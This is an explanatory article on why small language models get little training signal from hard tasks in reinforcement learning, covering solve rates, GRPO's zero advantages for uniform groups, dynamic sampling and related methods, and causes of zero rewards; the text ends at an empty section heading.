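# Task difficulty and zero reward in reinforcement learning for small language models

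## Tasks, graders and solve rates in reinforcement learning for language models

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it tries and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers now apply reinforcement learning to language models on a large scale, mostly with problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. The first models to succeed with this kind of training were OpenAI's o1 and the openly released DeepSeek R1, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training that follows pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text from the web.

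Reinforcement learning depends on the model already succeeding some of the time, because the model learns from the difference between its own good and bad attempts. OpenAI warns in *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to a training service it is now winding down, that a model with a 0% success rate on a task cannot improve this way. This limit affects small models most. Developers measure a model's size by its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and much of the open research on this kind of training uses models with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion of them. A problem that a 32-billion-parameter model can learn from may teach a 1.5-billion-parameter model nothing.

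### A sorting task and its grader

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 programs that generate problems and check the answers. One of them generates a random list of numbers and sends it to the model with a fixed instruction to write the numbers in ascending order on a single line. The model cannot run code, so it has to work out the order in writing. The program then sorts the same list and compares the result with the model's answer.

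A *task* is a request, such as to sort one particular list, together with the means of checking the answer. The *grader* is the part that checks the answer and returns a score. An *attempt* is one complete try by the model, from the first token to the final answer; many papers call it a rollout, and Anthropic calls it a trial in its engineering guidance on testing AI agents. The *environment* is the setting in which the model attempts tasks. The sorting environment is very simple and can produce as many tasks as anyone wants, but others are elaborate. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at start-ups that build environments, describe a working imitation of a spreadsheet program, in which a task might be to build a table of revenue by region, and a software project with a failing test, in which the task is to repair the code until the test passes. They also note that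 some people say "environment" where others would say "task".

Most research on reasoning uses a pass/fail reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For a mathematics problem, the grader extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. For code, it runs the tests. Some developers add a small reward for using the required response format, as *ReSyn* (2026) mentions.

The sorting grader of Zeng and colleagues is more generous than pass/fail. It gives −1 for an answer it cannot read as a list and −0.5 for a list of the wrong length. For any other answer, the reward is the fraction of positions that hold the right number, raised to the tenth power. A perfect answer gets 1, and a list of 20 with two numbers swapped gets about 0.35, where a strict pass/fail grader would give 0. The examples that follow use the strict version because it is simpler to reason about and because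 the trouble with small models is most severe under it.

### Before reinforcement learning: supervised fine-tuning

Developers usually put a pretrained model through *supervised fine-tuning* before reinforcement learning. The model trains on questions paired with good responses and becomes more likely to produce similar responses. Lambert says the model learns the question-and-answer format in this stage, which most later training requires. Supervised fine-tuning remains standard in the 2026 recipes he surveys, some of which run several rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning before merging the results into one model. Researchers sometimes skip it in experiments. For example, Zeng and colleagues ran some of their tests on a pretrained 7-billion-parameter model with no fine-tuning.

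In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce a successful example itself, whereas in supervised fine-tuning a person or a stronger model can supply one, even if the model being trained has never solved a similar task. Barber and Denain report an interviewee's observation that fine-tuning can work from a single good example, while reinforcement learning needs several attempts that differ enough to provide a signal.

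### One training step

Suppose the task is to sort ten numbers. The model attempts the same list several times, and the attempts differ because it picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns. The attempts at one task form a *group*. Group sizes vary. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) describes a typical recent set-up with 8 attempts per task and 16 tasks per step, or 128 attempts per update of the model. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open mathematics and coding models, gives a group size of 16.

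If three of eight attempts end with a correctly sorted list, the grader returns 1 for each of them and 0 for each of the other five, whether they leave out a number or put a pair in the wrong order. The training procedure then changes the model's parameters slightly, so that the tokens in the successful attempts become more probable in the same context and the tokens in the failures less probable. A pass/fail reward doesn't identify which step of a failed attempt went wrong. It gives every token in an attempt the same credit or blame, so a clumsy step in a successful attempt also becomes more probable. Over many groups of attempts, such accidents tend to cancel out, while steps that regularly lead to success, such as crossing off each number once it has been placed, keep becoming more probable. The procedure then moves to other tasks and later returns to the same ones. According to Lambert,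 some runs pass over a set of problems hundreds or thousands of times, compared with one or two for supervised fine-tuning.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is the best-known method for turning the scores into an update. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it and applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning, with 64 attempts per question. Both GRPO and an older method, proximal policy optimization, compare each score with an expected score. The older method trains a second network, typically about as large as the first, to predict the expected score, while GRPO uses the group's average score. In the sorting example the average is 0.375, so the three successes score above it and the five failures below. An attempt's *advantage* is its distance from the average, divided by how spread out the group's scores are. The advantage determines whether the update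 makes the attempt more or less likely, and how strongly. Because of the division, a lone success among many failures has an especially strong effect. When all the attempts fail or all succeed, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero. A group with at least one success and one failure is a *mixed group*, and under pass/fail reward the model learns only from mixed groups.

In the *DeepSeekMath* experiment, this procedure raised accuracy on MATH, a test of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. The fine-tuned model already solved nearly half of the test before reinforcement learning began, and sampling 64 answers per problem gave it many groups with both correct and incorrect answers to learn from.

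### The solve rate belongs to a model and a task together

Whether a group of attempts includes both successes and failures depends mainly on the *solve rate*, p. This is the probability that a single attempt by a given model, at a given point in its training, solves the task. At a solve rate of 20%, about one attempt in five succeeds over a long series, but a particular group of eight may contain no successes.

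A solve rate depends on both the task and the model. Difficulty can sometimes be treated as a property of the task alone, since sorting 20 numbers is harder than sorting ten for any model. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) fixes the prompt wording, the sampling method and any hard limits on the response, then defines the success probability for a particular question and a particular state of the model's parameters. Changing any of these can change the solve rate.

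The limit on response length can strongly affect the solve rate. The Skywork developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a cap of about 8,000 tokens per response, and at the start of training the cap cut off roughly 40% of responses before they reached an answer. The grader gave these responses 0, even if they would have turned out right. Training accuracy rose over the first 100 steps mainly because the model learned to finish in time, while its accuracy on the responses that did finish fell sharply. The solve rate alone would have suggested that the model was getting better at mathematics. Graders also differ in how they treat responses that are cut off. The grader in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* looks for an answer in the last 300 characters of a response whether or not the length limit cut it off.

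Smaller models tend to have a larger share of problems that they never solve. *SwS* (2025) used the same problem-writing model to generate competition-style mathematics problems of similar intended difficulty for four models of between 3 billion and 32 billion parameters. The smallest model had the largest share of problems that it got wrong on every attempt, and the largest model had the smallest share. The differences were small, but each model received problems on its own weak topics, so the comparison probably understates how much the models would differ on an identical set.

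A task's solve rate changes during training. Zeng and colleagues followed a set of sorting problems through a run and found that some suitably challenging problems became too easy, while others that had been too hard became solvable. Solve rates measured before training therefore become outdated, most quickly on the tasks where training is working.

### Four tasks and two models

An invented example has four tasks, A to D, which could be lists to sort, each longer than the one before. A large model solves them at rates of 95%, 60%, 20% and 3%, and a small model at 40%, 5%, 0.1% and 0%. The table gives, next to each solve rate, the chance that a group of eight attempts is mixed.

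| Task | Large model: solve rate | Large model: chance of a mixed group | Small model: solve rate | Small model: chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 34% | 40% | 98% |
| B | 60% | 98% | 5% | 34% |
| C | 20% | 83% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| D | 3% | 22% | 0% | 0% |

The large model has little left to learn from Task A, because about two groups in three consist entirely of successes, but A is the best of the four tasks for the small model. The large model can learn from nearly every group on Task B, while the small model can learn from one in three. The large model can also learn from C and, more slowly, from D. Labs that buy training tasks want their own model to solve them some of the time so that it can learn from them, and Barber and Denain's interviewees mention minimum solve rates of only 2–3%.

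The small model would need about 125 groups, or 1,000 attempts, to produce one success on C, so a developer who looked at a few dozen attempts would see only zeros on both C and D. Both are then *zero-reward tasks*, meaning tasks on which the model earned no reward in the observed attempts. Groups of 64, the size in *DeepSeekMath*, would raise the chance of a mixed group on C to about 6% and leave it at zero on D, while using eight times as much computation per group.

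If the developer samples the four tasks equally often, about 59% of the large model's groups are mixed, compared with about 33% of the small model's. Three-quarters of the small model's mixed groups come from task A, so it is in effect training mostly on that task. Half of its attempts go to C and D, which give it almost no training signal. The large model gets a useful signal from three tasks and some from the fourth. A description of the training data would not show this difference, because both models train on the same tasks in the same proportions.

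The small model's position on C may change. Barber and Denain report an interviewee's view that a set of tasks might deliberately include some with a 0% solve rate, because the model begins to solve them after some training on the easier ones. This requires practice on the easier tasks to build skills that the harder ones need. Sorting plausibly meets this requirement, since a model that can sort a long list must be able to sort a shorter one. Zeng and colleagues designed all 400 of their environments so that the harder problems contain the easier ones, as in sorting. There is much less reason to expect training on one task to help with an unrelated one.

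A developer can change what the small model trains on in a few ways. The *task mix* is the set of training tasks and the proportions in which the procedure samples them. Dropping D and doubling the share of B would change the mix. A *difficulty parameter* is a task generator setting that makes tasks harder or easier, such as the length of a list to be sorted. In the sorting environment of Zeng and colleagues, level 0 gives lists of about three numbers and level 20 gives lists of about 20. A *curriculum* is a rule that changes the task mix during training, usually from easier to harder tasks. For example, the small model might start with A and B and train on C only once its solve rate on C rises above a few per cent.

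## How a group of failed attempts leaves the model unchanged

Under GRPO, the rewards for a task reach the model only through the advantages of the attempts at it. For a group of G attempts, the advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (σ + ε)

where r_i is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards (a measure of how far they spread around the average) and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For every attempt, the training procedure also calculates a direction, which is the small change to the model's parameters that would raise the probability of that attempt fastest. It multiplies each direction by the attempt's advantage and adds up the products. An advantage of zero removes the attempt from the sum.

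Suppose a small model makes eight attempts to sort a list of 20 numbers and gets all eight wrong. Every reward is 0, so the average is 0 and every advantage is 0/ε, which is 0. The sum of the eight directions, weighted by their advantages, is therefore zero. The sum is also zero if all eight attempts succeed, because each advantage is then 1 − 1. Giving −1 for a failure does not help, because −1 minus an average of −1 is also 0. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, prove the general case and work out the advantages in mixed groups. With m successes in G attempts, each success gets √((G − m)/m) and each failure gets −√(m/(G − m)). Three successes in eight give 1.29 and −0.77, and a lone success gives 2.65 and −0.38.

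The zero does not depend on how the attempts failed. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a group of eight failures by a model that was able to run code. Four attempts used all 8,192 of their allowed tokens without running any code, a fifth ran out after one failed call, and the other three kept programming up to the turn limit and settled on a flawed algorithm. A teacher who read these attempts could give useful advice about each kind of mistake. A pass/fail grader gives all eight a 0, and multiplying the zeros by a larger number does not recover the information about what went wrong.

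A failed group adds nothing to the part of the update that depends on reward, but the parameters may still move a little. The original GRPO formula includes a penalty that pulls the model back towards a fixed reference version of itself, and *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that this penalty remains when the advantages are zero. A training step also normally contains other tasks, some with mixed groups.

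### Plain REINFORCE, learned baselines and penalties

REINFORCE, the simplest method of this family, multiplies each attempt's direction by its raw reward, without comparing attempts within a group. If the reward is 1 or 0, only the successes contribute to the update, so the method amounts to fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers, as the technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) shows. When there are no correct answers, the update is zero.

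The update is nonzero when the procedure compares rewards with something other than the group's own average. If the value network in proximal policy optimization predicts a score of 0.2 for a task and all eight attempts fail, each attempt gets an advantage of about −0.2, and the update makes all eight less probable. REINFORCE with a reward of −1 for failure has the same effect. But the update only lowers the probability of the attempts the model made. If the task is to sort twenty different numbers, there are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orderings, and only one is correct. Lowering the probability of eight wrong orderings spreads that probability over the others, which are nearly all wrong too.

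Even this push cancels out on average. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) gives the standard result that subtracting a fixed number from every reward for a task leaves the expected update unchanged, as long as the current model generated the attempts. This is because the probabilities of all possible attempts add up to one, so they cannot all fall together. On a task with a true solve rate of exactly zero, every attempt earns the same penalty, so the expected update is zero and any update from a single group is sampling noise. If the baseline is learned, its predicted score should also fall towards zero after enough failures, and the noise then fades.

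This noise can damage the model when most attempts in a run fail. *R3L* (2026) analyses a model that is confident in a wrong approach and almost never produces the right one. The updates mainly lower the probability of the wrong tokens, that probability spreads over alternatives, and the model can lose structured behaviour it already had. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports a similar problem in search agents, whose language broke down in training runs where negative advantages outweighed positive ones almost throughout. Many of the penalized attempts were well-formed text with a wrong final answer. This evidence is a correlation between the imbalance and the breakdown, but it fits the mechanism *R3L* describes. When the model never solves a task, leaving it unchanged may well be better than penalizing its attempts.

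### The chance of a mixed group

If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all G of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G and all succeed with probability p^G. The chance of a mixed group is what remains:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Solve rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 | G = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 12.0% |
| 2% | 14.9% | 27.6% | 72.6% | 92.5% |
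| 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The chance of a mixed group is highest at a solve rate of 50% and falls off equally on both sides, so a task that the model solves 98% of the time gives as few mixed groups as one that it solves 2% of the time. When p is small, the chance is roughly G times p, so doubling the group size has about the same effect as doubling the solve rate but takes twice as much computation. A larger group does not make successes more frequent. Sixteen groups of eight and one group of 128 contain the same expected number of successes, about 2.6 at a solve rate of 2%, but the larger group makes it likely that a single visit to the task yields a signal.

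The top row stays at zero for any group size. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls this row and the area near it the "dead zone" and describes it as the common case on its set of hard mathematics problems, where ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts.

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) uses the formula to find the solve rate below which most groups are uniform. This threshold, where a group has a one-half chance of being uniform, is about 8.3% for groups of eight, 4.2% for groups of 16 and 0.5% for groups of 128. In one of the paper's runs, 85% of groups were uniform at the worst point of training. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that uniform groups still take the full amount of compute to generate and grade.

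Putting the average solve rate of a whole training set into the formula overestimates the share of mixed groups. In the four-task example, the small model's average solve rate is about 11%. For groups of eight, the formula gives 62% at that average, almost twice the true share of 33%, because the average hides the two tasks that produce almost no mixed groups. Counting the mixed groups directly is safer, and Zeng and colleagues do this with a measure they call the effective prompt ratio.

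### A run that stayed at zero for 156 steps

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training on one or a few graphics processors, describes a first attempt at reinforcement learning in which the average reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. The task was far too hard for the base model and the grader gave no partial credit, so every attempt in every group scored zero. The run did not crash and kept using computation on attempts that could not produce an update.

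At the typical 128 attempts per step, Verma's 156 steps would come to about 20,000 attempts. A task with a solve rate of just 0.1% would have produced about 20 successes in that many. If his run was of a similar size, its solve rate was far lower, and running it longer would not have helped. Verma switched to an easier starting task, with harder ones to follow, and the same set-up began to learn. He now checks before a run that early groups contain different rewards, and decides in advance how many steps without a success he will allow before stopping.

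A model can still be learning during a run with long stretches of zeros. In a later run by Verma, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on hard competition mathematics with eight attempts per problem. About 70% of the steps showed a reward of 0, a loss of exactly 0 and no other sign of change. Verma had drafted the order to stop the run before he looked at the remaining steps, where the groups were mixed, the average reward was 0.48 and the model was improving steadily. The two runs differed in their share of mixed groups, which was zero in the earlier run and about 30% of steps in this one. Verma recommends logging the share of uniform groups from the first step and counting all-wrong and all-right groups separately, since the remedy for all-wrong groups is an easier task and the remedy for all-right groups is a harder one.

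### How a task can become solvable without teaching anything

A zero-reward task adds nothing to the update, but its solve rate can still rise because training on other tasks changes the same parameters. Suppose that sorting a list of 20 takes 20 placements and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. It sorts the whole list correctly in 0.08% of attempts, and less than 1% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures. If practice on lists of five raises the accuracy of each placement to 85%, the solve rate on the long list rises to 3.9%, and 27% of groups are mixed. The model can then start to learn from the long lists themselves.

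Real tasks have less in common with each other than the tasks in this invented example. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, measured the effect on 2,000 competition mathematics problems. A 1.7-billion-parameter model failed 147 of them in all of 64 attempts. They then trained the model with GRPO on the full set for 1,200 steps, with eight attempts per group, and tested those 147 problems at intervals. At the start, the model solved about 2% of them at least once in eight attempts, so its true success rate on a few had been above zero all along. The figure rose to about 24% by step 300 to 400 and then stopped rising, and more than three-quarters of the problems still gave no success at the end of training.

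The increase from 2% to 24% is an upper estimate of what the other tasks contributed, because the 147 problems were also in the training set. Once the model began to solve a few of them occasionally, their own mixed groups added to the increase. The plateau matters more for a developer with a fixed budget. Most of the benefit came in the first third of the run, and the remaining 800 or so steps still used eight attempts at a time on problems where the model had stopped improving.

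### Discarding uniform groups

The most common response is to keep uniform groups, where all attempts succeeded or all failed, out of the update. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this dynamic sampling in *DAPO*. Their model attempts each task 16 times, and the procedure discards uniform groups and draws more tasks until the batch is full of mixed ones. They were mainly concerned with tasks that had become too easy. As their 32-billion-parameter model improved, a growing share of groups was entirely correct, so the useful part of each batch shrank and the updates became noisier.

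On AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers, ordinary GRPO brought the model to 30%. Four other changes, most of them concerning the length of responses and the limits on each update, raised this to 42%, and adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50%. Dynamic sampling gave the largest single gain, although the order of the additions may have influenced how much each one appeared to contribute.

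Yu and colleagues found that the extra sampling did not lengthen training much. The slowest responses largely determine how long a round of generation takes, so additional attempts in parallel add little time, and the model needed fewer updates to reach the same accuracy. Others have reported more overhead. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a mathematics model for schoolchildren, reports that three to nine times as many samples were generated per batch. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that published learning curves can hide this overhead, because their "steps" count updates, and there may be five times as many sampling rounds. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling added overhead and also held back further improvement after about step 75.

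The number of extra attempts depends on how many tasks the model almost always solves or almost always fails. In the four-task example, dynamic sampling would have the large model attempt about 1.7 groups for every one it keeps, and the small model about three. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* calculates the expected number of attempts needed to get both a success and a failure on one task as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the solve rate. This is 3 attempts at a solve rate of 50%, 50 at 2%, 1,000 at 0.1% and infinite at zero.

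Dynamic sampling changes nothing for a task with no successes, because it discards a group that GRPO would have given zero weight. It benefits the other tasks, whose groups replace the discarded ones in the batch. In the example, the small model's batches would consist almost entirely of Tasks A and B. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that with a fixed group size, hard tasks are statistically certain to be discarded, and that training then narrows to problems of medium difficulty.

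Dynamic sampling may also be worse for the surviving hard tasks than it appears. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning from Hard Prompts* that it raises the average size of the penalty on failures more than the average reward for successes whenever the solve rate is below 50%. At a solve rate of 10% and groups of eight, the average penalty per failure grows by a factor of 1.92, while the average reward per success hardly changes. This happens because nearly half of all failures on such a task fall into groups with no success, where their advantage is zero, and dynamic sampling removes these failures from the average. Within a mixed group, however, the positive and negative advantages add up to zero with or without dynamic sampling, so the theorem describes which failures reach the update and doesn't show a shift in the balance inside a group.

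Their remedy is more persuasive than the theorem. They doubled the advantage of every success in groups where fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. On models of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, this beat GRPO, DAPO and a third method by about 5% in average accuracy over seven mathematics tests. Giving rare successes more weight than GRPO does seems to help, whatever the reason. The procedure still discards groups with no successes.

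### Giving failed tasks more attempts

A developer can have the model keep attempting a task instead of discarding a failed group. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026, *Train Less, Learn More*) based their AERO method on this idea after finding that more than 35% of tasks in their GRPO runs on 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models had no successful attempt.

They also looked for a link between the share of tasks on which every attempt failed and the quality of the model. At a series of checkpoints, they recorded this share for two versions of GRPO, along with each version's test score divided by the better of the two scores at that checkpoint. The correlation was −0.86, so the version with more all-failed tasks tended to be weaker. This does not establish that the failed tasks caused the difference. A weaker model fails more tasks, so the share of all-failed tasks is partly a measure of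 the model's quality. Checkpoints from the same run are also not independent.

AERO has an average budget of 16 attempts per task. It first makes eight attempts at every task and puts the rest of the budget in a shared pool. Tasks without a success then get two more attempts at a time until one succeeds, the pool runs out, or the task reaches 32 attempts. AERO then trims the groups of attempts. For tasks with few successes, it keeps every success and an equal number of failures. This leaves an average of about 4.6 attempts per task for the update, compared with 16 in GRPO.

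With AERO, the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model had no success on 26% of tasks, against 34% with GRPO and 35% with DAPO. A step took 19 minutes instead of 34. Average accuracy was 34.5% against 34.0% for GRPO, a difference that could be chance, so the benefit on this model was speed. AERO did more for a general model of the same size with no specialized mathematics training, which started at only 3.4% accuracy. It reached 23.4% with AERO and 21.2% with GRPO, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. Zhang and colleagues also ran GRPO on this model with five attempts per task, which took about as long per step as AERO, but accuracy reached only 5.6%. For a weak model with many rarely solved tasks, cutting the attempts from 16 to five removed most of the learning.

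If a task still has no successes when the attempts run out, AERO updates the model anyway. It replaces the group's average reward with a smoothed estimate, (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2). For 16 failures this is 1/18, or about 0.06, so every failed attempt falls slightly below the baseline and gets a negative advantage. The method keeps four of these attempts at random and pushes the model away from them. On a task with a true solve rate of zero, the smoothed baseline is the same for every group of a given size, so by the argument about fixed baselines, the expected update is zero and the rest is noise. Zhang and colleagues tested the smoothing on its own and found updates about 1.5 times as large and an accuracy of 32.2% against 31.8%. The gain in accuracy is small, and larger updates aren't necessarily better.

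*Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) describes a different procedure for groups in which all attempts fail. It replaces one of the failed attempts with a correct answer that the model gave to the same task earlier in training. This helps with tasks that the model used to solve, but not with tasks it has never solved.

### Giving rare successes more weight

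*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents MaxRL, which changes GRPO's advantage formula to divide by the group's average reward instead of the standard deviation. For groups of 16 attempts, the table compares the weights under MaxRL, GRPO, and REINFORCE without a baseline.

| Method | Each success, 8 of 16 succeed | The lone success, 1 of 16 succeeds | Each failure, 1 of 16 succeeds | Each attempt, none succeeds |
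|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, reward 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO | 1 | 3.9 | −0.26 | 0 |
| MaxRL | 1 | 15 | −1 | 0 |

The justification comes from supervised training, which maximizes the logarithm of the probability of the right answer. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes the probability itself, so raising a solve rate from 1% to 2% counts for much less than raising another from 50% to 100%. On a logarithmic scale, the two improvements are equal because each doubles the solve rate. Maximizing the logarithm requires weighting each task by 1/p, where p is its solve rate. At a solve rate of 2%, this weight is 50, compared with about 7 for GRPO with large groups and 1 for REINFORCE. MaxRL approaches the full weight only as groups grow. With 16 attempts, its weight is about 13, because many groups at that solve rate contain no successes.

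MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main tests with models of 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems with 16 attempts at each. During training, the MaxRL models also found at least one correct answer to a larger share of the problems than the GRPO models did, and the gap did not close. With a 360-million-parameter model on school mathematics, GRPO reached its best single-attempt accuracy after about ten passes over the data, sooner than MaxRL, but MaxRL overtook it at around 30 passes and kept improving until the end of the run.

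The advantage depends on the model finding a success. When every attempt in a group fails, the average reward is zero, so the algorithm cannot divide by it, and MaxRL sets the update to zero. MaxRL's formula for reducing noise subtracts the average direction of all the attempts. Keeping that term for all-failed groups would have pushed the model away from every failure, but the developers dropped it because the zero update performed better in their experiments. AERO takes the opposite approach, but its gain from smoothing was only 0.4 percentage points, so the case for learning from all-failed groups is weak.

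Another experiment used a tiny model of about 3 million parameters, trained to solve mazes. The model first received brief supervised training so that its solve rate would not be zero when reinforcement learning began.

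## Reasons a small model never solves a task

A zero solve rate does not show why the attempts failed. In Verma's run that stayed at zero for 156 steps, the task was far beyond the model. A length cap or a faulty grader would have produced the same result, and switching to an easier task would not have fixed either problem. The table lists five causes, and several can affect the same task at once.

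| Cause | What the failed attempts look like | Test | Can more training remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors compound over many steps | They start well and go wrong at different points | Shorten the task and see whether the solve rate climbs steeply | Yes, if the model sometimes solves shorter versions |
| The model lacks a fact or skill | They go wrong at the same point, or end early with a wrong answer | Put the fact or method in the prompt | Only if the model has the knowledge and seldom uses it |
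| The token or turn limit is too low | They stop at the limit without an answer | Raise the limit | Partly, if some attempts already finish |
| The answer format or tool interface defeats the model | The right answer appears in the text but scores 0, or commands fail from the start | Set a trivial task in the same format | Often, but correcting the instructions is cheaper |
| The task or grader is broken | Sound attempts score 0, including those of much stronger models | Run a known correct solution through the grader | No |

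### Small errors over many steps

Errors compound across steps when any mistake ruins the result, as in the example of sorting 20 numbers. On a task of 30 steps, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in about 21% of attempts (0.95^30 ≈ 0.21). A model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds in about 0.12%. If attempts are made in groups of eight, about 86% of the first model's groups contain both successes and failures, compared with about 1% of the second's, so the second model learns almost nothing from the task.

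Shortening the task raises the weaker model's solve rate by a much larger factor. Cutting it from 30 steps to ten raises the weaker model's rate from 0.12% to 11% and the stronger model's from 21% to 60%. If a model lacks a fact the task requires, however, its solve rate stays near zero until the shortened task no longer needs that fact.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate the task length at which the solve rate falls to one half. This length is ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, where p is here the accuracy per step. It is about 3 steps at 80% accuracy, 14 at 95% and 69 at 99%. The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects a mistake.

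Their experiment shows that the first assumption is too optimistic. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. All but the two smallest models, both with 4 billion parameters, got nearly every first step right. Even so, the chance of an error-free run fell below one half within 15 turns for the best model, which had 32 billion parameters, and sooner for smaller ones. Accuracy per turn also declined as the conversation went on. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later, except for those that reason at length before answering.

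Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, measured how far a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy departed from the formula. They linked school mathematics problems into chains, so that the answer to one problem supplied a number in the next, and graded only the final answer. The table shows the accuracy expected if errors were independent and the accuracy they observed, before and after two kinds of training.

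| Problems in the chain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted from single problems | 82.8% | 68.5% | 56.7% | 47.0% | 38.9% | 32.2% |
| Observed before training | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| After training on single problems | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 0.3% |
| After training on chains of one, then two, up to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% | 3.5% |

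Training on single problems improved the model's accuracy on single problems but barely changed its accuracy on long chains. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long tasks need skills that short problems do not exercise, such as keeping track of intermediate results. Training on progressively longer chains did help, and even raised accuracy on chains of six, which were not in the training set, from zero to 3.5%. At that rate, about a quarter of groups of eight attempts contain both correct and incorrect ones, so the model could begin to learn from chains of six directly.

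### A missing fact or skill

Some steps depend on a fact that the model cannot work out, such as the name of a configuration option or the year a museum opened. Small models can store fewer such facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, and newer models were no better than older ones of the same size. Better training has improved small models' reasoning, but Li's result suggests that it has not increased the number of facts they store.

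A model that answers a factual question wrongly may still have the fact stored. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO with a pass/fail reward to train three models of 7 billion to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions without reasoning first. The study removed test questions that asked for a fact in the training set, so any gain on the test had to come from better recall. It also sampled 128 answers to each test question before training, to measure how readily the models could already produce the correct answer.

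Of the questions the models first answered wrongly, training corrected about 52% of those with 9 to 16 right answers in 128 samples and 6–13% of those with none. The untrained models, when sampled 256 times per question, could usually produce the facts that training appeared to add, so reinforcement learning had mostly made stored facts easier to retrieve. None of the methods that Yang and colleagues tried gave a meaningful gain on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts on which the models began at 4–5%.

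In the same experiment, zero-reward tasks were still useful for training. Questions the model never answered correctly in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone achieved about 83% of the gain from the full dataset. The models occasionally produced a correct answer during training, and GRPO then reinforced it. This is more likely with short factual answers, which take little compute to sample many times, than with tasks that take thousands of tokens per attempt.

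The most direct test for a missing fact is to put the fact in the prompt. If the solve rate rises, the model either lacked the fact or could not retrieve it. Giving the model more guidance without the fact can separate these two explanations. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to reason recall more facts than their ordinary versions, and that prompts leading the ordinary versions through a topic level by level closed most of the gap. If the model still fails when the prompt contains both the facts and the plan, as in the running-total experiment, it is failing to carry out the steps.

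A fact that the model never produces has to come from elsewhere, such as supervised training, a document in the prompt or a search tool.

### Limits on tokens and turns

A model that works correctly but slowly scores zero if it reaches the token limit before it answers. In Verma's first version of Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every attempt. When he raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, it cut off only about 3% of attempts, and the average reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3.

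Training can shorten a model's answers only if some attempts already finish within the length cap. When the cap cut off 40% of the Skywork model's responses, the model learned to finish in time but became less accurate. In Verma's first version, no attempt finished, so training had nothing to reinforce.

Raising the length limit does not always help when attempts run into it. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that when very large models were trained with a loose answer format, responses grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat, because the model kept adding garbled text after its answer and never stopped. A higher limit would have allowed more of this text. Giving credit only to responses that ended immediately after the answer solved the problem.

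### Answer formats and tool interfaces

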